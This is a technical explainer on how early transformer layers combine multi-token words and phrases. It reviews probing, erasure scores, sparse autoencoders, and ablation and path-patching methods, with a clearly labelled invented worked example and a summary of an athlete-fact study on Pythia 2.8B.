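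A probe can stop recovering "Star" at "Wars" only if "Star" was readable there first, and only attention could have moved it there. The result therefore supports the copying account, though the copy is often temporary.

Feucht and colleagues turned erasure into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\right).$$

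Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign is positive if that token is inside the sequence and negative if it comes before the sequence. A sequence scores high when this probability falls for tokens inside it but not for tokens before it.

However, the score measures more than forgetting. For a two-token sequence, only two of the five terms concern tokens inside it, so complete forgetting contributes at most 0.4. Feucht and colleagues report an average of 0.72 for "storm", which their tokenizer splits in two. By the formula as printed, at least 0.32 of that must come from outside tokens that became easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

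When Feucht and colleagues used the score to list each model's implicit vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles, about 45% of the sequences from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, but the list contained fewer than 2% of such words and entities in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or entities. They point out that this model has a vocabulary four times as large, so it may group longer expressions instead, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". They couldn't tell such cases from errors of the method because there is no reference list of the phrases that a model treats as units.

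### Is erasure the same step as building the phrase?

The loss of the separate tokens would make sense if a representation of the whole replaced them. *From Tokens to Words (2024)*, a study of the "inner lexicon" of language models, examines how a whole-word representation becomes decodable from the pieces of a split word. In Busigin and Pinter's split words, the late vector at "lder" closely resembles the vector for an intact "folder", which also suggests that a whole-word representation forms.

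A single MLP neuron could both write a phrase feature and erase the phrase's individual tokens. In the toy stream, "social security" gives (0, 1, 1, 0), where the second coordinate is for the current token and the third is for the copied one. With a fifth coordinate added for the phrase, a neuron that fires on "social security" and writes (0, −1, −1, 0, 1) leaves the stream at (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The phrase is then readable and both tokens are gone. The neuron doesn't fire on "social worker", so the copy of "social" remains.

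The probe results would be much the same if one MLP wrote the phrase and a later component removed tokens that were no longer useful. The copy may also still be present. Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on random tokens, so the probes would not detect the earlier pieces of a finished word if the model stores them in different directions. Other vectors written on top of the copy could also obscure it.

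The probes' failure to recover the current token counts against the idea that attention alone builds these features. Copying adds "Star" at the position of "Wars", but it leaves the embedding of "Wars" in the residual stream. For a probe to fail to recover "Wars" as well, some component has to cancel that embedding or add enough other information to obscure it.

The timing also fits poorly with a single early step that both builds the phrase and removes its parts. In Llama, the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 both receive the copied token, but the erasure score counts only what disappears after those layers. If one step does both, it often happens after layer 1, or several layers share it. A direct test would track both measures for the same words, layer by layer, and then disable one MLP. If that MLP does both, disabling it should make the whole word harder to decode and the separate tokens readable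 again.

### Dictionary features in attention outputs

Probes find only the features that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions, often called a dictionary, and reconstructs each vector from a few of them at a time. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* applies the method to the combined output $z$ of all the heads in a layer:

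$$z \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + b_i).$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i$ is its strength. For GPT-2 small, most layers got a dictionary of 24,576 features.

The study takes $z$ before the model mixes the heads, so each feature's direction splits into twelve segments, one per head. A head's share of the feature is the length of its segment divided by the sum of all twelve lengths. A second method holds the attention pattern fixed on a given text. This makes $w_i \cdot z$ a sum of contributions from each source token, so a researcher can see which earlier token activated the feature.

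For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, one of the study's researchers inspected the ten features with the largest share from that head. In layers 0 to 3, these features were mainly about single tokens and bigrams.

| Layer | Typical features | Some of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the token "of"; following "S" | Head 5: duplicate tokens. Head 9: long-range context |
| 1 | Roman numerals; following "L" | Head 5: successions or related pairs |
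| 2 | "never been"; beginnings such as "un-" | Head 3: short phrases after words like "both" and "every" |
| 3 | fragments such as "world's X" | Head 0: duplicate tokens |

Both the labels and the weight analysis indicate that head 5 of layer 0 attends to duplicates. The study also identifies head 11 of layer 4 as a previous-token head, based on all ten of the head's features. The study's list of notable heads includes none of the three layer-0 heads that Gibson calls detokenization heads, but the list is only a selection.

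The "following 'S'" and "following 'L'" features require only a copy of the previous token. "Never been" looks like a real phrase feature, but the autoencoder's own ReLU may have combined the two words. If a local-context head writes a plain sum of "never" and "been", an autoencoder feature with a suitable negative bias fires only when both are present, as an MLP neuron would. The dictionary would then contain a phrase feature even though the attention output is only a sum.

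Computing the interaction contrast on $w_i \cdot z$, before the ReLU, can separate the two cases. In layer 0, a contrast clearly above zero would mean that the heads themselves respond to the pair through their attention weights.

The researchers were surprised to find a feature in layer 9 that completes "and a half" after a number, because they expected an n-gram to need a logical AND and therefore to belong in an MLP. But nine MLPs have already run by layer 9, so a head could be moving a combination that one of them computed.

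In a small two-layer model, several local-context heads together build a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Three heads in the second layer each explain more than a tenth of the feature's variance. Across all heads, "Which" as a source token explains over half of the variance, and over 95% when the feature is strongly active. The feature does not require a particular current token as well, so copying "Which" forward is nearly enough to compute it.

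The layer-0 dictionary is less reliable than its reconstruction score suggests. With about three active features per token, its reconstruction recovers 99% of the prediction quality lost when the layer's attention output is zeroed. But zeroing is a harsh baseline, so even a mediocre reconstruction can score well against it. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, replacing layer 0's attention output with the reconstruction noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right name. The study concludes that its dictionaries are probably not adequate for analyzing layer 0 on that task.

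### Later dictionary methods

Newer methods could trace a phrase feature further, to both the inputs and the output of an attention head. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) decomposes the vectors that enter an individual head and the vector that leaves it. A researcher could then relate an output feature at "security" to an input feature at "social", which isn't possible with a dictionary of outputs alone. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also looks for units smaller than the head, and notes that earlier research mostly established what heads do in contexts chosen in advance.

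*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) examines how the next layer could use a feature by projecting the feature's direction into that layer's QK circuits. It looks for features that focus attention on a few targets or attract attention from many positions. For a phrase feature, a strong match would mean that later heads can read the phrase direction, but the weights alone can't establish that they do so on real text.

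*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that many apparent phrase features represent phrases. It compares residual vectors from real text with the vectors that single tokens produce on their own, and finds very high similarity across all the models and layers tested. The vector for the current token alone is often nearly the closest match. In one of its analyses, only 24% of the dictionary's features did not respond to any single token. A feature that fires on "social security" may therefore be responding only to "security".

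It also reports that the most common trigger for a feature is a single token in early layers and a bigram in later ones. This is compatible with bigram features in GPT-2's early attention outputs, because the residual stream always includes the current token's embedding, which dominates it early on, while a previous-token head's output mostly excludes the current token.

### Next-token predictions in the first MLP

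The first MLP also contains much of a model's knowledge of which token usually follows another, which requires no copying. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a model that can predict the next token from the current token alone. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask that sets most of them to zero, so that the remaining weights' predictions would match how often each token follows the current one.

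In GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, subnetworks of about ten million weights were enough to match bigram statistics closely, whatever the model's size. The subnetworks' surprisal (a measure of how unexpected each token is) had a correlation above 0.95 with surprisal computed from true bigram statistics. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP held more of these weights than any other part of the model. In an untrained model, the match to bigram statistics was worse, but the first MLP still held the most weights, so their location partly reflects the architecture and the training objective.

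When Chang and Bergen removed the subnetworks from the full models, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token. Removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution had almost no effect.

The first layer as a whole moves the residual stream towards the next token. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the input embeddings and to the final vectors, and measured how far each map rotates a typical direction. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the angle to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the angle to the output from 70.5 to 46.

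These predictions can look like phrase features in at least three ways. First, at "social", the first MLP may write a vector that raises the probability of "security", so a probe applied at the first word of each phrase can detect "social security" before the second word has appeared. Second, at "security", the same MLP writes a prediction that depends on "security" alone, which helps a probe detect the phrase if its negative examples are mostly random tokens. Third, a researcher who labels dictionary features by the tokens they make more likely can mistake a feature that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" for one that detects "Barack Obama".

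An interaction contrast removes this source of error. The part of the first MLP's output that depends only on the current token is the same after "social" as after "national", so it cancels out. In GPT-2, the first MLP also receives the copied token, and only the part of its output that depends on both tokens remains.

### What a sound probe needs

To show convincingly that a probe detects a two-word phrase, an experiment has to rule out the simpler explanations that the probe detects only one of the words, adds up separate signals from both, or picks up the surrounding text.

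Gurnee and colleagues' negatives deal with the first one but not the second, because an additive probe, which sums a separate contribution from each word, can pick out any single phrase. To test for a joint effect of the two words, a researcher can train one probe to recognize several phrases and include negatives that swap their parts. For "magnetic field" and "credit card", these negatives are "magnetic card" and "credit field". An additive probe can classify at most three of these four correctly, so accuracy well above 75% across many such sets of four requires a joint effect.

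Holding out word pairs makes the test stricter. For example, a probe could be trained on "magnetic field" as a phrase and on "magnetic card" and "credit field" as non-phrases, then tested on "credit card". If the score is a sum of one term per word and is exactly 1, 0 and 0 for the training pairs, it must be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for "credit card", where the correct score is 1. A correct answer is good evidence of a general signal for known phrases, but a wrong one is harder to interpret, because a model could give "credit card" its own direction without having a direction shared by all phrases.

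A flexible probe may also learn a distinction that the model doesn't make. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn arbitrary labels. For phrases, a researcher could invent pairs such as "credit factors", match them to real phrases in word frequency, and train a separate probe for each. A probe could use copied tokens alone to detect "credit factors" about as easily as "credit card", so only better detection of the real phrases would be evidence that the model treats them differently.

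The embeddings provide two further baselines. A probe on the current token's embedding shows how much can be predicted from the second word alone. "Diego" almost always follows "San", so even this probe would do well on unfiltered text. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the embedding layer as well as on every later layer. At the embedding layer, a probe can only name the previous token by using such regularities. The second baseline, a probe on both tokens' embeddings concatenated, is equivalent to having a head that copies perfectly. If a probe on the stream after the first attention layer does no better than that, the heads have supplied only the two words.

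The context also needs to be controlled, because passages that end in "social security" are more likely to mention pensions or benefits earlier on, and the averaging heads in GPT-2's layer 0 bring such words into the vector. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that contextual clues of this kind improved the scores of their random directions. Using the same preceding text for all four pairs in a square removes these clues but makes some sentences odd. A probe trained on such sentences should also be tested on natural ones, because a model may process "magnetic card" differently when it doesn't fit the preceding text.

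## How ablation and path patching test the mechanism

A probe that passes these controls shows that information about a phrase is in the residual stream, but not which component put it there. To find out, a researcher can change one component's output while the model runs and measure how the probe's score changes. Four prompts and two probes are enough to do this for layer 0 of GPT-2 small. The experiment below is a proposed design, and all its scores are invented.

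### Four prompts and two probes

The four prompts begin with the same text, such as "The minister spoke about", and end in "social security", "social services", "national security" and "national services". All four phrases occur in ordinary English, so the model never has to process an odd pair like "Los Diego". Repeating the experiment with a few hundred different openings shows how much the results vary.

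Let $m$ be the residual stream at the last token after the layer 0 heads have added their outputs, and let $M(m)$ be the MLP's output, so the stream after the layer is $m + M(m)$. The researcher uses other texts to train one probe for "social security" on $m$ and another on $m + M(m)$, then keeps both fixed. Retraining them after each intervention would instead test whether the phrase can still be read from what remains.

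Let $x$ be 1 if a head has copied "social" and 0 if it has copied "national", and let $y$ be 1 for "security" and 0 for "services". Suppose the first probe's score is $x + y$ and the second probe's score is

$$s = 0.5x + 0.5y + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1),$$

where the last term comes from the MLP. In the order above, the four prompts score 2, 1, 1 and 0 before the MLP and 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after it. The interaction contrast, the part of the scores that isn't a sum of separate effects of the two words, is 0 before the MLP and 2 after it. Separately trained probes have different scales, so with real data the researcher should divide each contrast by the spread of that probe's scores before comparing them.

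### What each head adds directly

The stream is a sum, so the second probe's score is one too. With $w$ for the probe's weights and $h$ for each head's output,

$$s = (e_t + p_t)\,w^{\top} + \sum_{h} h\,w^{\top} + M(m)\,w^{\top} + \text{constant}.$$

Ferrando and colleagues describe the same decomposition for a model's next-token scores, using the predicted token's output vector where this test uses the probe's direction. The researcher can split a head's term further into one part per source token to see how much of it comes from "social". If the probe reads a normalized stream, the decomposition holds only when the normalization's divisor stays constant.

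In the example, the head adds 0.5 on "social security" and the MLP adds 2. The MLP adds its 2 only if the head has delivered "social", so its larger contribution doesn't make it four times as important. Measuring direct contributions doesn't reveal this dependence, so the researcher has to intervene on the model.

### Three ways to ablate a head

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, reports that this method gives noisy results. It points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant.

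Zero ablation can completely hide a head's effect. Suppose the head writes 0 after "social" and −1 after any other word, and the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h + y)$, which is the same function as before with $h = x - 1$. Zero ablation sets $h$ to 0 everywhere, so the neuron now fires on "national security" as well. The score for "social security" doesn't change, so anyone looking only at that prompt would conclude that the head is irrelevant.

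Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts, so the result depends on which texts are used. An average over the four prompts sets $x$ to 0.5, so the neuron still gives 0.5 on "social security". An average over thousands of texts, few of which have "social" in that position, removes nearly all of the signal. However, an average of many different copied words may not resemble any output the head produces.

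Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another real prompt. If the output on "national security" replaces the output on "social security", only the first word changes, and whatever the head copies from "security" stays the same. This makes resample ablation the best default here. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also recommends such replacements over zero and mean ablation in most situations, because the choice of prompts determines which information changes.

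### Patching in both directions

Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another and recomputes everything after it. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching *noising* when the output from an altered prompt goes into the original run, and *denoising* when the output from the original prompt goes into the altered run. Noising tests whether the component is necessary to keep an effect, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore one.

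An imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the difference between noising and denoising. A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the altered prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves the wrong word in place of "Peace".

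Inserting the "social" output into "national security" raises the second probe's score from 0.5 to 3, while inserting it into "national services" raises the score only from 0 to 0.5. The interaction contrast is the difference between these two effects, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

The effect of a patch therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) show that, in general, the standard patching estimate mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, but are negligible if the model is nearly linear, apart from a constant, between those activations. Vaidvanathan and Arbour treat the interactions as a useful diagnostic, and for a phrase feature they are what we want to measure.

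### Path patching, step by step

The output of a layer 0 head reaches the second probe directly through the residual stream and indirectly through the MLP. Activation patching changes both routes, while path patching changes only one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching between a sending head and one or more receivers, such as the queries of a later head.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the alternative prompt, and save the activations.
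2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the alternative prompt and every other head frozen at its original output.
3. Let the MLPs and normalization steps recompute in this run, and save the input that each receiver would get.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, replace only the receivers' inputs with the saved ones, and let all later components respond.
5. Measure the change in the outcome, averaged over many pairs of prompts.

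Step 3 recomputes the MLPs, so a route from the head through an MLP to the receiver counts as direct. That suited a study of attention heads, but here it would merge the two routes the experiment has to separate. To avoid this, the researcher makes the first MLP the receiver.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* generalises the method to any set of routes. It copies parts of the computation until every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a layer with attention $A$ and an MLP $M$, the usual output $M(A(x) + x) + A(x) + x$ becomes

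$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = M\big(A(x_3) + x_2\big) + A(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four inputs are the same, this is the ordinary layer. Setting $x_3$ to "national security" and the other three to "social security" changes only what attention sends to the MLP. Setting $x_1$ to "national security" instead changes only what attention sends directly to the probe.

To do this for a single head, let $m' = m - h_{\text{social}} + h_{\text{national}}$ be the stream with that head's output replaced. The two path patches are then

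$$\text{into the MLP only: } m + M(m'), \qquad \text{into the probe only: } m' + M(m).$$

In the invented example, the second probe gives these scores when the researcher uses the "national" output in all four prompts, which leaves the two "national" prompts unchanged:

| Head's "national" output goes to | social security | social services | national security | national services | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
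| nothing (no patch) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | **2** |
| MLP and probe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | **0** |
| MLP only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | **0** |
| probe only | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | **2** |

If this head is the only source of information about the first word, patching both routes removes all of that information. The contrast must then be zero no matter where the model combines the words, so patching each route separately is needed to locate the combination. Removing "social" from the MLP's input eliminates the contrast, although a trace of "social" still reaches the probe directly. Removing the direct route lowers both "social" scores by 0.5 but leaves the contrast at 2.

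*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* also gives a way to score a hypothesis about which routes matter. All the other routes receive the alternative input, and the score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the other routes altered}}{\text{average change with every route altered}}.$$

For "social security", altering everything changes the score by 2.5, and altering the direct route changes it by 0.5. The hypothesis that only the MLP route matters therefore explains 80% of the effect on the score, even though the MLP accounts for all of the contrast. A high proportion means that the chosen routes are sufficient on the tested prompts, but other routes may be sufficient too. For example, if a majority vote among many identical components determines the output, any majority of them explains the whole effect.

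### What each explanation predicts

The table has two rows for copying alone, one for a plain sum and one for attention weights that depend on the pair. The last three columns give the contrast after the MLP when one head's output comes from the "national" run.

| Explanation | Contrast before MLP | Contrast after MLP | Patch both routes | Patch MLP only | Patch probe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
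| Copying alone, plain sum | about 0 | about 0 | about 0; "social" scores fall | about 0; scores hardly change | about 0; "social" scores fall |
| Copying alone, attention depends on the pair | above 0 | similar | falls to 0 | little change | falls to about 0 |
| Copying plus MLP | about 0 | above 0 | falls to 0 | falls to about 0 | little change |
| Several heads substitute for one another | about 0 | above 0 | little change until all are patched | little change until all are patched | little change |
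| Probe reads the current token only | 0 | 0 | no score changes | no score changes | no score changes |

A real model may well combine several of these mechanisms. For instance, GPT-2 small could have some pair-dependent attention in layer 0 and a much larger interaction after the MLP. Each path patch would then remove part of the contrast.

Layer-0 heads run in parallel, so removing one doesn't change another's output. They can substitute for each other only if they already carry the same word and the MLP's response levels off. Suppose two heads each contribute 1 for "social" and the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-3)$, where $u$ is the sum of both contributions plus $2y$, and $y$ is 1 when the current word is "security". On "social security", $u$ is 4 and the output is 1. Removing one head lowers $u$ to 3 but leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers $u$ to 2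 and the output to 0.

Denoising finds such heads more easily. In "national security", $u$ is 2 and the output is 0, and inserting the "social" output of either head alone raises the output to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend denoising for OR structures like this one and noising for AND structures. A phrase feature with redundant copying has both structures, so the researcher needs both denoising and noising.

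The last row assumes resample ablation. Zero ablation can change the score of a probe that reads only the current token, because a local-context head may also copy that token.

### Controls

Before patching, the researcher should confirm that swapping the first word changes the scores. This baseline check is one of ten steps in an example activation patching checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026). Other steps include checking that the altered prompts are natural and repeating the analysis with other metrics, prompts and random seeds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching and new families of prompts, and adding control patches of unrelated states.

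A head's output depends on its attention weights and the values it copies, which a researcher can patch separately. Patching in the values from "national" while keeping the original weights tests whether the head's effect depends on the word it copies. Using the same average attention pattern for all four prompts removes any contrast caused by attention that varies with the word pair.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a harsher version that spreads each ablated head's attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens. At the tenth position, each of the ten tokens gets a weight of 0.1. This removes the preference for the previous token, but it also brings in tokens the head normally ignores, so a changed score could come from either change.

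Patching the wrong position is a simple test of the code. The MLP works on each position separately, so replacing a layer-0 head's output at an earlier token can't affect either probe at "security", and any change indicates a bug. To test whether the effect depends on adjacency, the researcher can compare "social spending on security" with "national spending on security". With these prompts, a sharp previous-token head should have almost no effect on the probe, while a head that averages over many tokens should have nearly the same effect as before.

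In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens. A researcher would patch these heads first, singly and together, and then patch randomly chosen sets of three other heads for comparison. Adding a random vector with the same norm as $h_{\text{national}} - h_{\text{social}}$ shows how much the score moves after any change of that size.

### Unnatural activations

An ablation can give the MLP an input unlike any it received in training, and the effect may have little to do with phrases. Taking the replacement activations from natural prompts reduces this risk. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swapping names in a sentence with adding random noise to their embeddings. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer in GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With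 noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping the names preserved the normal pattern, with the names' roles reversed.

The noise also made a layer-0 head that normally helps with the task appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that early heads are affected most because they read the noisy embeddings directly. This is a particular concern for experiments on layer 0.

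Natural prompts don't entirely remove the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce vectors outside a model's normal range and can activate circuits that are usually dormant. Path patching also creates a mismatch, because $m + M(m')$ combines a direct trace of "social" with an MLP output computed for "national". A linear probe adds the two, but later layers might respond to the combination in unexpected ways. This is one reason to measure the effect immediately after layer 0.

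Patching only the part of a vector along the probe's direction carries a related risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such a patch can succeed through a parallel pathway the model doesn't normally use, although researchers disagree about how common this is.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched vector $a$ lies from the normal ones:

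$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the component's ordinary outputs. By default, the library flags values above 2. Taken literally, that threshold is too low for an attention head, because normally distributed vectors in 64 dimensions have a typical $D$ of about 8. A better threshold would come from the values of $D$ for ordinary outputs that the researcher did not use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

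### Compensation and normalization

Later components can partly replace an ablated head. When *Interpretability in the Wild* removed the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output, GPT-2 small's preference for that name dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the original component usually still has a measurable effect.

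Only the layer 0 MLP comes between a layer 0 head and a probe placed directly after that layer, so later layers can't hide the head's effect from the probe, though they can hide it in a test of whether the model uses the phrase. Such a test might measure the difference between the model's scores for "benefits" and "adviser" as the next word. Two papers, one by Heimersheim and Nanda and the other by Zhang and Nanda, recommend measuring a difference of this kind before the scores become probabilities. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probabilities can miss a component that lowers the right answer's score, because a probability already near zero can hardly fall. A score difference can also rise just because the patch lowers the wrong answer's score, so researchers should check both scores separately.

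Normalization can compensate for an ablation without any other component changing its output. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a score, everything else adds 2, and the divisor is 1.25. The normalized score is 2.5/1.25 = 2. If removing the head lowers the divisor to 1, the score is still 2/1 = 2, so the head appears to have no effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalization could respond to the ablation. Researchers can measure it by comparing the result when the divisor is recomputed with the result when the original divisor is held fixed. The same check applies to the normalization before GPT-2's first MLP.

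Zeroing that MLP is a poor test of its role in phrases. Zhang and Nanda note that it strongly affects GPT-2's output regardless of the task, so zeroing it would disrupt much more than phrase processing. Replacing its output on "social security" with its output on "national security" changes much less.

### When the first MLP can't see the head

In Pythia, the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so a layer-0 head's output cannot reach the layer-0 MLP. Google DeepMind treats this MLP as effectively a second embedding of the current token. Patching a layer-0 head's output into it must have exactly zero effect, so that result is not evidence about whether later MLPs help build phrases.

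The experiment has to move one layer later. Let $m$ now be the stream after the whole of layer 0, and let $A_1$ and $M_1$ be the attention and MLP of layer 1. The stream after layer 1 is

$$m + A_1(m) + M_1(m).$$

A layer-0 head's output $m$ can reach a probe after layer 1 directly, through the layer-1 heads, or through the layer-1 MLP, so the researcher replaces $m$ with $m'$ along one path at a time. If patching only the MLP term $M_1$ removes the contrast, the MLP combines the token information. If patching only the attention term $A_1$ removes it, the layer-1 heads combine the information, and the researcher can patch their attention weights and values separately to see how.

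## What interventions on trained models found

The most thorough interventions so far on early copying in trained models were on Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2-7B. In Pythia 2.8B, attention in the first two layers copies information about an athlete's first name to the surname's position, and the MLPs in the next five layers map the full name to the athlete's sport. Attention and MLPs have similar roles when Llama 2-7B rebuilds a word from two tokens, but the decisive attention there is in layer 1, not layer 0.

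### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B completes sentences about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about another athlete with the sport missing. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Without a threshold like this, a model guessing at random among the three sports would get about 333 of 1,000 unknown athletes right, and the team would count those guesses as facts the model knew.

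Names are useful for studying phrases because one person's first name can be combined with another's last name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone named Michael Duncan does.

The team used path patching from each component directly to the output and found a small set of heads that write the sport at the end of the prompt. These heads mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important is head 20 of layer 16. The team combined its OV circuit with the output vectors for the three sports to build a linear probe from the model's weights, without training. When this probe replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

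The same probe, applied to earlier layers at the last name token, was right about 90% of the time by layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8. Removing all the text before the name made little difference. The model therefore looks up the sport from the name itself, and hints in the prompt don't explain the probe's success.

To find out when the model combines the parts of each name, the team replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy dropped slightly, but ablating the attention of layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic for the lookup. With the later attention removed and the weight-based probe in place, the simplified circuit reached 94% accuracy using the MLPs up to layer 15 and 85% using only those up to layer 6.

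These ablations removed whole attention layers, so they don't show which heads carry the first name. Ferrando and colleagues cite the work as an example of previous-token heads joining two-token names. That reading is reasonable, but a local-context head could also join them.

### Two names as a literal sum

For athletes with one token for each name, the first two layers simplify much further. The team fixed each head's attention at its average, so that the pattern could no longer depend on the names, and replaced the output of MLP 1 with its average. Write $e_F$ and $e_L$ for the embeddings of the first and last names and $M_0$ for the MLP of layer 0. The vector that enters layer 2 at the surname is then

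$$x = \underbrace{e_L + M_0(e_L)}_{\text{last name}} + \underbrace{e_F A_0 + \big(e_F + M_0(e_F)\big)A_1}_{\text{first name}} + \text{constant}.$$

$A_0$ and $A_1$ are the combined OV matrices of the heads in layers 0 and 1, with each head weighted by its average attention from the surname to the first name. Layer 0 can copy only the raw embedding of the first name, while layer 1 can also copy what MLP 0 has added to it. The constant comes mostly from the marker at the start of the text.

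In Pythia, $M_0$ receives one token at a time, so this is still a function of the first name plus a function of the last name, and the interaction contrast is exactly zero.

This simplification lowered accuracy only modestly. Averaging out MLP 1 reduced the simplified circuit's accuracy from 94% to 90%, or from 85% to 81% when the circuit stopped at layer 6, and holding the attention fixed reduced it little further. Google DeepMind reports that the resulting model, a sum followed by MLPs 2 to 6, was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

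This is strong evidence that early heads don't have to build the pair themselves, because the experiment removed all attention that varied with the pair without doing much damage. But it shows only that plain copying is sufficient. The intact model may also use some pair-dependent attention.

MLP 1, where Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for compound words, is not needed to recall an athlete's sport. The team guesses that it instead helps later heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, so that they attend to it.

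### From the sum to the sport

To measure how well a probe can identify the sport before those five MLPs act, the team trained a classifier on 80% of the athletes and tested it on the other 20%. On the summed names, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some of the accuracy above chance probably comes from names that only one athlete has, since their embeddings can contain a hint of the sport.

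Testing on unseen athletes matters here. With 1,500 names and 2,560 dimensions, a linear probe could simply memorise its training set from the sums. It can't memorise the sport of an athlete who was never in that set, so when accuracy on held-out names rises through the MLP layers, the additional knowledge must come from the model. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with the clearest jump between layers 4 and 5. (The 90% figure at layer 6 comes from the weight-based probe on the full model, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 50%, though trained probes on the full model gave a similar picture.)

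The team then tried to work out what the five MLPs compute and, by its own account, mostly failed. It did rule out the simplest hypothesis, that each neuron takes the two names directly as input, activates for a set of known athletes and outputs everything the model has stored about them.

Performance fell significantly when the team cut the connections between pairs of MLPs, one at a time, by replacing what passed along each connection with an average. It fell most for connections that start at MLP 2. This is evidence against that explanation, under which the MLPs would work in parallel without needing one another.

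The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 and compared the effects on nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year of his draft and the year of an Olympic Games, which may stand out only because both answers are years.

The most direct test used the interaction contrast, which the team calls "non-linear excess", averaged over about a hundred alternative first names and surnames. The team measured how much each neuron's GELU increased this contrast, which separates neurons that compute a new AND from neurons that amplify one computed earlier. The new ANDs that went straight to head 20 of layer 16 added up to a median of about 23% of the whole pair-specific effect on the probe, so most of the joint effect passes through intermediate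 steps. The team warns that this calculation required many subjective choices, although the result held up under different ones.

A second hypothesis fared better. In "hash and lookup", the first MLPs scramble the sum into a code that is different for every name, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and later MLPs attach the facts. To test the scrambling, the team swapped surnames between two known athletes and computed

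$$\frac{\lVert M(\text{Michael Jordan}) + M(\text{Tim Duncan}) - M(\text{Michael Duncan}) - M(\text{Tim Jordan})\rVert}{\text{the same length, with two unrelated unknown names in place of the swapped ones}}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the length of the interaction contrast of an MLP's output. The ratio is 0 if the output is a plain sum and near 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the originals than strangers' names are. It was between 0.6 and 0.7 for most of the MLPs and slightly lower for MLP 2.

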